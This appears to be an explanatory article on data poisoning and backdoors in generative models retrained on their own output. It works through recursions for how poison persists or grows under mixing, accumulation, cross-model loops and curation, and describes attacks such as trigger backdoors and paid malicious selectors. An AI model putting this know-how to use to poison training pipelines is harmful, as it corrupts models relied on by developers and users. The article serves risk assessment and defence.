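# Data poisoning in models repeatedly retrained on their own output

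## What retraining on self-generated data is, and how it can be poisoned

Generative models are programs that produce new text, images or other data resembling their training examples. Developers often retrain them on data that includes the models' own earlier output, which creates a *retraining loop*. *Data poisoning* is the deliberate manipulation of training data to change how the trained model behaves. In a retraining loop, poisoning may affect models well beyond the first one trained on the tampered data, because each model produces part of the next one's training data.

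### Why models end up training on their own output

A set of photographs or sentences can be treated as samples from a distribution, a rule that gives every possible photograph or sentence a probability. Nobody can write this rule down. In the standard formulation, set out in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026), training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ until the model's own distribution $p_\theta$ comes close to the unknown distribution $p_{data}$. The model then generates something new by sampling from $p_\theta$. A language model does this one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the cycle repeats. A setting called temperature changes the probabilities. When it is below 1, common continuations become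 even more common and rare ones almost stop appearing.

So a batch of generated data is a finite sample from an approximation. That matters as soon as someone trains on it.

Some of this training is accidental, because developers scrape data from the web, which is full of model output. Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, found pictures from several earlier image generators in LAION-5B, the collection of web images used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Developers also generate training data on purpose, and price is an obvious reason. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compares what a fixed budget buys for the later stages of training, allows $13,000 for 10,000 human-annotated examples and estimates that each costs orders of magnitude more than a synthetic one. In medicine, synthetic records are also appealing because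 real ones are scarce and private.

Distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", is another route. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. A single round of distillation is not a loop, but it becomes part of one if the student's output is later used to train its own successors. Models from several developers can also train on each other's output. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) treats the single-model loop as the special case of such a network in which every model trains only on its own output.

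Finally, in *curation*, users, filters or a reward model (a model that scores outputs) select which generated items go into the next training set. A service might show a user four images, record which one they keep, and train the next model on the kept images. This selection changes the data's distribution before the next model is trained on it.

### One round, and three ways to assemble the data

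Take an image generator whose training set consists of 1,000 animal photographs. The numbers are absurdly small, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. One *round* of the loop has three steps:

1. The model generates 1,000 new pictures.
2. The developer assembles a training set that includes some or all of them.
3. The developer trains the next model on that set, either from scratch or by further training of an existing model.

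In practice, the first step may happen in public over many months, as users post generated pictures and a scraper later collects them. Some of these pictures may come from older models; *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) allows for output from any earlier generation.

Most of the disagreement in the research literature turns on the second step. Under *replacement*, the developer discards all earlier data and trains only on the newest output. Under *mixing*, the developer combines the newest output with *external data*, meaning any training data in that round that the model did not generate, whether clean or poisoned. If $s$ is the *self-generated share*, the fraction of the round's new training data that the model produced, the next model learns from the blend

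$$(1-s)\,p_{external} + s\,p_{model}.$$

Replacement is the case $s = 1$. Under *accumulation*, the developer keeps everything gathered so far and adds each new batch to the pile.

Accumulation keeps the original data in the training set, but its share shrinks towards zero if every round adds only generated data. If a developer starts with 1,000 photographs and adds 1,000 generated pictures each round, the photographs make up half of the set after one round and one eleventh after ten. With mixing, the developer can add the same fixed set of real data every round or collect fresh real data each time. Alemohammad and colleagues showed that these two versions behave differently.

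### Model collapse

Suppose exactly one of the 1,000 original photographs shows an okapi, and the model learns the frequencies perfectly, so that each picture it generates has a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing an okapi. The chance that a batch of 1,000 pictures contains no okapis is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If this happens under replacement, the next model trains on a set without okapis, gives them probability zero, and cannot bring them back. If okapis survive the first round, they face a similar risk in the second. The chance that they have vanished reaches about 73% by the fifth round and 84% by the tenth.

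Averaged across runs, the share of okapis stays the same. In some runs, the sample by chance contains two or three okapis instead of one, and the next model learns the higher rate. These runs exactly balance the ones where okapis die out. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that with perfect learning and finite samples, a single category eventually takes over completely, and each category's chance of being the survivor equals its original probability. Okapis therefore have a 1 in 1,000 chance of filling the whole dataset, and otherwise they disappear.

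If 100 of the 1,000 pictures in each round are instead fresh photographs from the original source, there is about a 10% chance per round that at least one of them shows an okapi, so no loss is permanent. Under accumulation, the original okapi photograph stays in the training set.

*Model collapse* is the loss of quality or diversity that results from repeated training on generated data. It can happen without an attacker. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish an early stage, in which a model loses the rare parts of the distribution (the "tails"), from a late stage, in which its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less. They attribute collapse mainly to finite sampling, with further error from networks that cannot represent the true distribution and from biases in the training procedure.

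The researchers also tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on a standard collection of Wikipedia text, had it write continuations of passages from that text, fine-tuned the next version on the continuations, and repeated the process. The first version had a perplexity of 34 on real text (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). When later versions saw none of the original text, their perplexity was about 20 to 28 points higher. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, the damage was minor. In one example, the ninth generation responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

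Alemohammad and colleagues found something similar in image generators and named it Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, after mad cow disease. They trained sequences of models on faces and on handwritten digits. When new models were trained only on generated data, quality and diversity both fell within five generations, and a faint cross-hatching in the faces grew stronger each time. Sampling that favoured cleaner-looking pictures kept quality up but made diversity fall faster. Including a fixed set of real images only delayed the decline, but adding enough fresh real images in each round stopped it.

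These early results made retraining on generated data look close to hopeless, largely because they assumed that each round's new data replaces the old. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on simple children's stories and compared replacing the data each round with accumulating it. Error on held-out stories rose under replacement but stayed level or fell under accumulation. Since the larger dataset could by itself explain the difference, they ran a control in which a purely synthetic dataset grew at the same rate. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, which suggests that keeping the original data matters, not just having more data. A diffusion model for molecular shapes showed the same pattern. For variational autoencoders, an older kind of image generator, error still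 rose under accumulation, but much more slowly than under replacement.

However, nobody can train on an endlessly growing dataset. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) let real and synthetic data accumulate but trained each new model on only a fixed-size subset. Performance degraded gradually, falling between the two extremes.

Part of the remaining dispute is about terminology. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse, some of them conflicting, in 28 papers. Their best example is a curve from Alemohammad and colleagues, which shows the error of a face generator doubling by the fifth iteration and then leveling off. The model had collapsed according to Alemohammad and colleagues, who count any worsening, but not by the definition of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, which requires error to grow without limit.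 Schaeffer and colleagues argue that deleting all earlier data every round is unrealistic and that developers can readily avoid the catastrophic versions of collapse, though they take the loss of rare data seriously.

*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises work on "strong model collapse", in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is compatible with the findings on accumulation, since error can stay bounded without falling.

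### Adding an attacker

Data poisoning, unlike the problems described so far, is deliberate, and the attacker's aim determines what to look for. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by goal. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse at everything. A targeted attack changes the model's behaviour only on chosen cases, which makes it harder to notice. A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

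A targeted attack on a generative model often introduces a bias. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes attacks that change how strongly two features are correlated in the training data. An attacker might tie smiling to one sex in a set of portraits without changing how common smiles are overall. Other models trained on the generated portraits can then pick up the bias.

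The technical report *Apertus* (2025) describes a harmless backdoor that the developers of Apertus, an open language model, planted in their own training data for research. They wrote 50 conversations in which a user asks a question in English followed by a nonsense string, and the assistant answers in German. They included each conversation twice in the pretraining data. They wanted to learn whether so few examples could teach the model a behavior that survives the later stages of training, where nothing reinforces it.

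Researchers call this kind of survival *persistence*. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) define it as how well an attack keeps working under new conditions, such as further training on clean data, defences or a change of task. They also distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the training procedure. If the developer in a retraining loop trains each new model from scratch, the old parameters are gone, so poison from an earlier round can persist only through data, either as old poisoned examples still in the training set or as generated examples that carry the behaviour.

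An attacker can influence a retraining loop without breaking into any system. One way is to plant material on websites that scrapers visit. Another is to manipulate how the data is curated. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) studies attackers who use only public voting or ranking to gradually pull a model away from what its real users prefer.

The term "model self-poisoning" can mislead, because it doesn't require an attacker. Bohacek and Farid (2023), in *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, use it for retraining a generator on its own images, which is a form of model collapse. In their tests, this left Stable Diffusion producing distorted faces. Xie and Hu distinguish poisoning from collapse by intent, since an adversary designs poison deliberately, while collapse comes from natural drift. The data alone may not show which occurred.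 As Bohacek and Farid point out, the same kind of contamination can come from careless scraping or from someone who fills websites with bad images on purpose.

Still, the distinction between collapse and poisoning matters in practice. Collapse tends to show up in measures of quality and diversity, but a good backdoor leaves them unchanged, so a loop can carry one and look healthy. A remedy for collapse also doesn't necessarily remove poison. Accumulation keeps the okapi photograph in the training data, and it would keep a poisoned photograph there too. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, Wang, Niu and Li (2026) prove that a loop which accumulates everything and receives fresh real data each round converges to the true distribution, but that it converges to the biased distribution if the incoming data stay biased in the same way.

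That suggests that poison lasts, but *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) reports that ordinary poison rarely appears in the synthetic data that a poisoned language model produces. Attackers who influence selection can push in the same direction every round. Does a retraining loop dilute poison, preserve it or amplify it?

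## Describing the loop and the attacker, and making a first prediction

How much of the training data will end up poisoned depends on a few facts about the loop and the attack. An assessor can collect most of them before running any experiment, then use simple arithmetic to make a first prediction.

### What to find out about the loop

The assessor needs to know how the developer assembles each round's data. Real pipelines can combine replacement, mixing and accumulation. In the "expanding" cycle in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (2023), for example, the developer keeps all earlier data and adds a new batch each round, with 90% of the batch from the model and 10% fresh from the original source. If a mixing loop reuses a fixed set of external data that contains poison, the developer adds the same poison every round.

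A developer who generates training data on purpose can easily establish the self-generated share $s$. For scraped data, the developer has to estimate $s$, because there is no reliable way to detect generated content (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*).

The assessor should also ask which parameters each round of training starts from. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) compares restarting every round from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's parameters), trained on human text, with continuing from the previous round's checkpoint. Continuing from the previous checkpoint discards old synthetic data, but that data still influences the parameters, so poison can persist through them as well as through the training data. Restarting from the same checkpoint is safe only if that checkpoint is clean. If an attacker poisoned the data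 used to train it, every round starts with a poisoned model. Starting each round from random weights prevents any poison from carrying over through the parameters, but it takes much more compute.

### What to find out about the attack

An attacker can enter the loop at four points:

- the first corpus, from which the original model learns before any retraining;
- the external data of later rounds;
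- the selection of generated outputs, which needs its own arithmetic because it changes how often existing outputs appear in the training data;
- an upstream model, meaning a separate model whose output the developer uses as training data.

A poisoned upstream model is one more source of poisoned external data for the downstream loop. The poison share $\varepsilon$ then equals the upstream model's share of the training data multiplied by the fraction of its output that carries the poison.

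The assessor must also know whether the attack happens once or continues. This depends on how often poison enters the training data, which can differ from how often the attacker acts. For example, an attack is continuing if the attacker tampers once with a corpus that the developer reuses every round, or poisons a web page that stays online and gets scraped again each year.

The last quantity is the carry-over ratio $\rho$, which depends on the poison and on how the developer generates data. A backdoor with a rare trigger may have a $\rho$ close to zero, because ordinary prompts don't contain the trigger and the model's answers look normal. The attacker usually can't choose those prompts. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* gives this as the reason poison stayed below 0.1% of the synthetic data even when 40% of the upstream model's training data was poison. Other kinds of poison carry over more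 readily. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied a related step, in which a language model rewrites web pages before training. About two thirds of the planted false claims survived the rewriting, while less natural poison, such as strings meant to make a model malfunction, tended to disappear.

### The poison share in a mixing loop

Let $m(t)$ be the poisoned fraction of the training data in round $t$. In the next round, the attacker supplies a fraction $\varepsilon$ directly. The model supplies a fraction $s$, and a fraction $\rho\,m(t)$ of what it supplies carries the poison. Therefore

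$$m(t+1) = \varepsilon + s\rho\,m(t).$$

Suppose each round's training set has 1,000 pictures. The model generated 900 of them and 100 are external, including 10 from the attacker, so $s = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 1\%$. Suppose the model also copies the poison perfectly ($\rho = 1$). The first round of the attack has 10 poisoned pictures. The resulting model reproduces them at the same rate, so 9 of its 900 pictures are poisoned, and the attacker's next 10 bring the total to 19. A round later the total is about 27. Each round the loop loses a tenth of its existing poison and gains 10 new poisoned pictures, so the total levels off at 100.

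The tenfold rise, from 1% to 10%, only brings the poison up to its share of the external data, 10 pictures out of 100. The large volume of clean generated data dilutes the poison at first, but this is temporary because the generated data gradually takes on the composition of the external data.

More generally, if $s\rho$ is below 1, the share approaches the limit

$$m^* = \frac{\varepsilon}{1 - s\rho},$$

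and the gap to the limit shrinks by a factor of $s\rho$ every round. With perfect copying and $s = 0.9$, the share passes the halfway point in the seventh round and reaches 6.5% in the tenth.

If instead the model reproduces only a twentieth of the poison ($\rho = 0.05$), the limit is about 1.05%. Nearly all the poison in any round's data then comes from the attacker's additions in that round, so the feedback hardly matters. The following values all use $s = 0.9$, with $\varepsilon = 1\%$ for the continuing attack.

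| $\rho$ | $s\rho$ | Limit under a continuing attack | Poison from a single injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 1.05% | falls by 95.5% each round |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.8% | falls by 55% each round |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10% | falls by 10% each round |
| 1.05 | 0.945 | 18% | falls by 5.5% each round |
| 1.2 | 1.08 | saturates at 91% | grows by 8% each round at first |

The last column covers an attacker who poisons the data once and then stops. After that, $\varepsilon = 0$ and the poison share is multiplied by $s\rho$ each round. With $\rho = 1$, the share decays as $s^t$. It halves every round if half the data is self-generated, about every 7 rounds at $s = 0.9$, and about every 69 rounds at $s = 0.99$. Under pure replacement ($s = 1$), the share doesn't decay on average, although chance eventually removes the poison or makes it universal, as with the okapis.

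Chance matters in the other cases too, because the recursion gives only the average across many runs. Starting from 10 poisoned pictures at $s = 0.9$ and $\rho = 1$, the expected number drops below one in the 22nd round. By then most runs have no poisoned pictures left, and the poison cannot return without a new injection.

When $s\rho$ exceeds 1, even a single injection can grow. At $s = 0.9$ this requires a $\rho$ above about 1.11, so the model must produce the poison more often than it saw it. Curation that favours the poison could have this effect, and so could a low sampling temperature if the poisoned response is already the most common one in its context. Growth has to stop, at the latest, when every generated picture carries the poison. In the example, 910 of the 1,000 pictures would then be poisoned, leaving only the 90 clean external ones.

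A loop can saturate even below this threshold. At $\rho = 1.1$, $s\rho$ is 0.99, yet the formula gives a limit of 100%, which is more than the loop can hold. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026) studies a system where something similar happens, an anomaly detector with a memory bank of examples it has classified as anomalous. The detector uses the bank to decide what to add next, so wrong entries lead to more wrong entries. The probability that the next entry is wrong is close to $a + bx$, where $x$ is the fraction of wrong entries already in the bank. That gives a limit of $a/(1-b)$, where $a$ corresponds to $\varepsilon$ and $b$ to $s\rho$. Across 96 settings, $b$ was between 0.93 and 0.96, which is safe by the simple rule. But $a$ was large enough to push the limit to its ceiling, and when anomalies arrived in rare bursts, more than 90% of the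 bank's entries were wrong. An assessor should therefore compute the limit as well as check whether $s\rho$ is below 1.

Measurements from a few rounds may be enough to do this. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyses the same kind of recursion for predictive models that influence the data they later train on, and shows that the strength of the feedback can be calculated from three consecutive models. In the example, the number of poisoned pictures rose from 10 to 19 to 27.1. The ratio of the increases, 8.1 to 9, is 0.9, which is $s\rho$. This ratio and the counts are enough to calculate the limit of 100 long before the loop reaches it. The method assumes that $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$ stay constant, and with real measurements the small differences between rounds would be noisy. Someone must also be able to recognise the poison, which is hardest for the attacks that matter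 most.

### Poison that travels between models

If two models train on each other's output, poison can pass from one to the other and back. Suppose 90% of model A's training data comes from model B and 90% of B's comes from A, both copy perfectly, and an attacker adds 1% poison to A's data each round. Then $m_A = 0.01 + 0.9\,m_B$ and $m_B = 0.9\,m_A$, so the poison settles at 5.3% of A's data and 4.7% of B's. B ends up with almost as much poison as A even though nobody attacked it. An assessor who looked only at B would find a self-generated share of zero and might conclude that there was no loop.

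*Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* gives a stability condition for networks of any shape. Each model has an amplification factor, which measures how strongly its retraining magnifies a disturbance in the synthetic data it receives. The condition can hold only if, for every closed path of data flow, the product of the amplification factors and data shares along it is below 1, so one strongly amplifying path is enough to violate it.

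*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) applies this kind of threshold to a whole population of datasets and models, using the mathematics of infectious disease. Models and datasets contaminate each other, and contamination persists if the reproduction number exceeds 1. The paper estimates reproduction numbers of 1.10, 2.62 and 6.63 in three scenarios. However, many of the inputs are rough guesses, and the paper counts synthetic text of any kind as contamination, though most of it is harmless. We can infer little about poison from these estimates, because its carry-over can be far lower.

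### When the developer keeps everything

Accumulation changes the arithmetic because old poison stays in the training set. Suppose the first corpus and every later batch are the same size, and let $M(t)$ be the poisoned fraction of the pool after $t$ batches. The next batch has a poison share of $\varepsilon + s\rho\,M(t)$ and makes up $1/(t+1)$ of the enlarged pool, so

$$M(t+1) = \frac{t\,M(t) + \varepsilon + s\rho\,M(t)}{t+1}.$$

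If the attack happened once, in the first corpus, then $\varepsilon = 0$ and this simplifies to

$$M(t+1) = M(t)\left(1 - \frac{1 - s\rho}{t+1}\right).$$

A mixing loop removes the same fraction of the remaining poison every round. Here the fraction shrinks as the pool grows, because each new batch matters less. Multiplying the factors together gives a decay of roughly $t^{-(1-s\rho)}$, or $t^{-(1-s)}$ with perfect copying. (The logarithm of the product is about $-(1-s\rho)$ times the sum $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{t}$, which grows like $\ln t$.)

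The poison share falls extremely slowly when most of the data is self-generated. Halving it requires multiplying the number of rounds by $2^{1/(1-s)}$, which is 4 at $s = 0.5$ and 1,024 at $s = 0.9$. At $s = 0.9$, the share left after 10 rounds would not halve until about round 10,000, whereas a mixing loop would halve it in about 7 more rounds. No developer will retrain a model 10,000 times, so the poison is permanent for practical purposes.

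At a low $\rho$ such as 0.05, by contrast, the exponent is 0.955, so doubling the pool roughly halves the poison share. The generated data is then almost clean and dilutes the poison nearly as well as fresh data would.

Accumulation also makes poison build up more slowly. With a clean first corpus and the earlier attack ($s = 0.9$, $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and perfect copying), the poisoned share still approaches 10%, but it is only 1.9% after ten rounds and 3.4% after a hundred, compared with 6.5% after ten rounds of mixing. Even poison that amplifies itself spreads slowly. At $s\rho = 1.08$, a single injection in a mixing loop doubles about every nine rounds, while in an accumulating loop each doubling takes nearly 5,800 times as many rounds as had already passed. A developer who keeps everything therefore has more time to notice a new attack, but more trouble undoing an old one without deleting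 data.

If the developer trains on a random subset of the pool, as Kazdan and colleagues do in their experiments, the expected poison share is the same as in the full pool. Sampling adds randomness, so a rare poison may be missing from some rounds and return in later ones.

### What the convergence theorems add

The recursions count poisoned items and assume a known $\rho$. Wang and colleagues instead measure the distance between everything the model generates and the true distribution. In their accumulating loop, $\alpha$ is the fraction of each new batch that is real data, which is $1-s$ here.

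The proof rests on two assumptions. The first is that, given $n$ independent, uncontaminated samples from a distribution, the training method comes within a constant times $n^{-p}$ of that distribution. The same constant and the same $p$ must work for a whole class of distributions, and any blend of members must also belong to the class, because the pool is a blend. The second assumption is that a distribution's distance to a blend is no greater than the weighted average of its distances to the ingredients. Many standard distance measures meet this requirement, including total variation and Wasserstein distance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that likelihood and cross-entropy do not directly fit the theory, which is a significant gap, since developers normally train language models with cross-entropy.

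Under these assumptions, the distance after $t$ rounds is at most a constant times

$$t^{-\min(p,\;1-s)},$$

with an extra factor of $\log t$ when $p$ and $1-s$ are equal. If $p$ is smaller, the training method is the bottleneck and the generated data does not worsen the rate. If $1-s$ is smaller, the supply of real data is the bottleneck. For simple estimators $p$ is often 1/2, which puts the switch at half real and half generated data.

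At $s = 0.9$ the bound falls only as $t^{-0.1}$, the same exponent as for a single injection of poison. The exponents match because the proof contains essentially the same product. Early errors persist in the same way as poison injected once. The first models make errors because they were trained on little data, these errors enter the pool with the generated data, and later models reproduce them while fresh data slowly dilutes them.

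The theorem gives an upper bound, so by itself it doesn't show that real loops are this slow. Turgeman and Tirer provide some evidence that they can be. They study accumulation for a simple generative model, a Gaussian (bell curve) with a mean and covariance, and derive the exact convergence rate for the mean, up to constant factors. When less than half of each batch is generated, the estimate converges as fast as it would on real data alone. Above half, convergence becomes arbitrarily slow as the generated share approaches 100%.

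They also determine when the loop converges if the real share shrinks over time. In each round, the fresh real data is some fraction of the whole pool at that point, and the loop converges to the truth if and only if these fractions sum to infinity. For a single injection with perfect copying, the recursion gives the same criterion, with clean external data in place of real data. With equal batches, a clean share that falls as $1/\log t$ is just enough to remove the poison eventually. If the share falls as any power of $t$, however small, some of the original poison remains forever.

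None of these results depends on the "real" data being true. If those data have a constant bias, the loop of Wang and colleagues approaches the biased distribution at the same rates as before. An attacker who poisons 10 of every 100 external pictures creates such a bias. The loop then converges to a distribution with 10% poison, which the recursion also gives for $\rho = 1$. The two agree because the theorem assumes that the model reproduces its training distribution ever more accurately. Such a model also reproduces the poison at its frequency in the training data, so $\rho$ approaches 1. The theorem does not cover a generator that keeps producing too little or too much of the poison, and for such a loop the theorem's limit can be far too high or too low.

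Hardt calls the part of the data that does not depend on the model the "stable signal", and proves that suitably regularised retraining converges towards it even when the model's own influence is much stronger. A steady supply of poison is part of the stable signal because it does not depend on the model.

What if the bias fades, because the developer gradually cleans up the sources or the attacker loses interest? If the bias in the incoming data shrinks as $t^{-q}$, the bound becomes

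$$t^{-\min(p,\;q,\;1-s)},$$

again up to a logarithm. With half of each batch real and $q = 0.2$, the cleanup is the bottleneck, and halving the bound takes 32 times as many rounds. At $s = 0.9$, on the other hand, improving $q$ beyond 0.1 gains nothing in the long-run rate. Even an immediate and complete cleanup of the sources leaves the old poison in the pool, along with everything that earlier models generated from it.

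### Stability around a poisoned dataset

*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard result for loops that mix in the same fixed real dataset every round. Each round starts training from the previous round's parameters. The developer adds $\lambda$ generated examples for every real one, so the generated share of the data is $s = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

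Let $\theta^*$ be the parameters that fit the real data best. The theorem uses three further quantities, two of them under new letters here because the original ones already have other meanings:

- $d$ is the Wasserstein distance between the best model's output and the real data, so it is zero if the model can represent the data perfectly.
- $c$ is the minimum curvature of the average log-likelihood of the real data at $\theta^*$. It must be positive, which means that moving away from $\theta^*$ in any direction makes the fit worse.
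- $L$ limits how quickly the curvature of the log-likelihood can change from one data point to another near $\theta^*$.

If

$$\lambda\left(1 + \frac{Ld}{c}\right) < \frac{1}{2}$$

and the first model starts close enough to $\theta^*$, then retraining converges to $\theta^*$, and the remaining error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. This version assumes unlimited samples. With finite samples, a second theorem shows that the parameters stay near $\theta^*$ with high probability, at a distance that depends on the sampling and optimisation errors.

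The condition is sufficient, but Bertrand and colleagues leave open whether it is necessary. It is also strict, because even a perfect model ($d = 0$) requires $\lambda < 1/2$, so less than a third of the training data may be self-generated. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) removes this limit by proving convergence for any self-generated share below 100%, provided the best model is close enough to the data. For a perfect model, the error in the parameters is then multiplied by about $s$ each round, which matches the $s^t$ decay of a single injection.

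The stability theorem applies to whatever distribution the reused dataset came from. If 10% of that dataset is poison, $\theta^*$ is the best fit to data with 10% poison, and the loop is stable around a poisoned model. If a developer repairs the model without cleaning the dataset, the loop brings the poison back, and a stronger stability guarantee means it returns faster. Suppose the developer removes every trace of the poison from the model and resumes the loop with $s = 0.3$ and perfect copying. The next round's training data is 7% poisoned, because 70% of it comes from the reused dataset. The share rises to 9.1% in the following round and 9.7% in the one after that.

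The theorem does help against a one-time disturbance outside the reused dataset, such as a single bad batch of generated data, as long as the reused dataset is clean. But it applies only if the disturbance leaves the model close to $\theta^*$, and it does not give a value for how close the model must be.

The theorem may also fail to cover backdoors. It requires $c$ to be positive, which means that every change away from the best parameters must make the model fit the data worse. But a backdoor may change only the model's response to a trigger that never occurs in the training data. Removing it would then leave the fit unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the theorem does not apply. If each round continues from the previous checkpoint, training may do nothing to remove such a backdoor, even when none of the training data is poisoned.

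## Predicting the effect when people or filters select the outputs

The recursions so far treat the carry-over ratio $\rho$ as a constant, but under curation it varies. If users keep the pictures they like, popular pictures make up a larger share of the next training set than of the model's output, and unpopular ones make up a smaller share. The size of the difference depends on what else the model produces at the time. An attacker can exploit this by taking part in the selection, without adding any data ($\varepsilon = 0$).

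### Honest selectors

In the theory of Ferbach and colleagues, a user sees $K$ outputs drawn independently from the current model and keeps one. Each output $x$ has a reward $r(x)$, which measures how much users like it, and the user keeps it with probability proportional to $e^{r(x)}$. The user is about 2.7 times as likely to keep an output as one whose reward is lower by 1. Image generators such as Midjourney show four pictures per prompt, so $K = 4$ is realistic.

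Write $u(x) = e^{r(x)}$ for the weight that users give an output. Suppose the developer trains the next model only on the kept outputs, and the model learns their distribution perfectly. Then

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,H(x), \qquad H(x) = K\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{u(x)}{u(x) + u(y_1) + \dots + u(y_{K-1})}\right],$$

where the $y_j$ are the other outputs on the screen. $H(x)$ is the carry-over ratio that selection gives to $x$. It never exceeds $K$, because an output can at best win every time it appears. As $K$ grows, chance differences between the competitors average out, and the rule becomes

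$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{u(x)}{\mathbb{E}[u]}.$$

In the large-$K$ limit, the average of $u$ rises by exactly $\mathrm{Var}(u)/\mathbb{E}[u]$ per round, so it keeps rising as long as the model produces outputs with different rewards. For finite $K$, Ferbach and colleagues prove that it rises by at least $\frac{K-1}{K}\mathrm{Var}(u)/u_{max}$ per round. In the long run, only the outputs with the highest reward remain, in the same relative proportions as in the first model's output.

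They also relate this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of tuning models to human preferences. That method usually includes a penalty for straying from the original model. At large $K$, $t$ rounds of selection and retraining give the same distribution as the method with a penalty of strength $1/t$. Each further round therefore has the same effect as reducing the penalty, even though nobody has chosen to reduce it.

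Honest selection can amplify poison too, so an attacker who can hide poison in outputs that people like doesn't need help from the selectors. Suppose 1% of the first model's pictures carry a flaw that users cannot see, 5% of its pictures have the top reward, and all the flawed pictures are in that 5%. As the loop discards everything else, the flawed share rises to 20%. If the flaw were equally common at every reward level, its share would stay at 1%.

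### Adding malicious selectors

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, by Xiukun Wei and Xueru Zhang, considers a company that pays people to use a rival's service and keep the wrong outputs. These people make a fraction $\varphi$ of all selections, the *malicious selector share*, and follow a different reward $\tilde r$. For large $K$, Wei and Zhang derive the rule

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\left[(1-\varphi)\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}[e^r]} + \varphi\,\frac{e^{\tilde r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde r}]}\right].$$

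The bracketed expression is again a carry-over ratio, the weighted average of the ratios that users alone and attackers alone would produce.

What does this do to the users' average? Write $v = e^{\tilde r}$, multiply both sides by $u$ and sum over all outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[u] = (1-\varphi)\frac{\mathbb{E}[u^2]}{\mathbb{E}[u]} + \varphi\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[uv]}{\mathbb{E}[v]}.$$

The averages on the right refer to the current model. Since $\mathbb{E}[u^2] = \mathrm{Var}(u) + \mathbb{E}[u]^2$ and $\mathbb{E}[uv] = \mathrm{Cov}(u,v) + \mathbb{E}[u]\,\mathbb{E}[v]$, the change in one round is exactly

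$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[u] - \mathbb{E}_t[u] = (1-\varphi)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{\mathbb{E}[u]} + \varphi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,v)}{\mathbb{E}[v]}.$$

The users contribute the variance term, which is never negative. The attackers contribute the covariance, which is positive if they tend to favour the same outputs as the users and negative if they favour the opposite ones. They can lower the users' average only if the covariance is negative enough for its term to outweigh the variance term. Attackers who pick at random have a constant $v$ and a covariance of zero, so they only slow the improvement by a factor of $1-\varphi$. Wei and Zhang therefore design their attack to make the covariance as negative as possible, with a penalty that keeps $\tilde r$ close enough to $r$ to avoid suspicion.

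The covariance depends on what the model currently produces, so its sign can change during retraining. Suppose users give poor, fair and good pictures weights of 1, 2 and 3, while attackers give fair pictures a weight of 20 and all others a weight of 1. The model starts with 80% poor, 10% fair and 10% good pictures, and $\varphi = 0.4$. The covariance is positive at first, and the users' average rises from 1.3 to 2.1 in four rounds as fair pictures displace poor ones. By then the covariance is negative, and the average falls back towards 2 as the good pictures die out. Honest selection would have taken it to 3. Measuring the covariance only at the start would therefore make these attackers appear harmless.

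### What the published bounds establish

Wei and Zhang do not state this identity. They give bounds for any $K$, of which the lower one is

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_t[u] + \frac{K-1}{K}\left[(1-\varphi)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{u_{max}} + \varphi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,v)}{v_{min}}\right].$$

The upper bound has $u_{min}$ and $v_{max}$ in the denominators instead. Comparing both bounds with the identity shows that, for large $K$, they are correct when the covariance is negative. When it is positive, $v_{min}$ and $v_{max}$ must swap, because dividing a positive number by the smallest possible $v$ gives a value too large for a lower bound. At small $K$, the sign of the covariance is only a guide, because each comparison between two outputs also depends on which others are shown with them.

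A further lemma covers loops that add the same real data every round, with $\lambda$ selected outputs for each real example. It says that the users' average eventually stays above

$$\mathbb{E}_{data}[u] + \varphi(1+\lambda)\,\mathrm{Cov}_{min},$$

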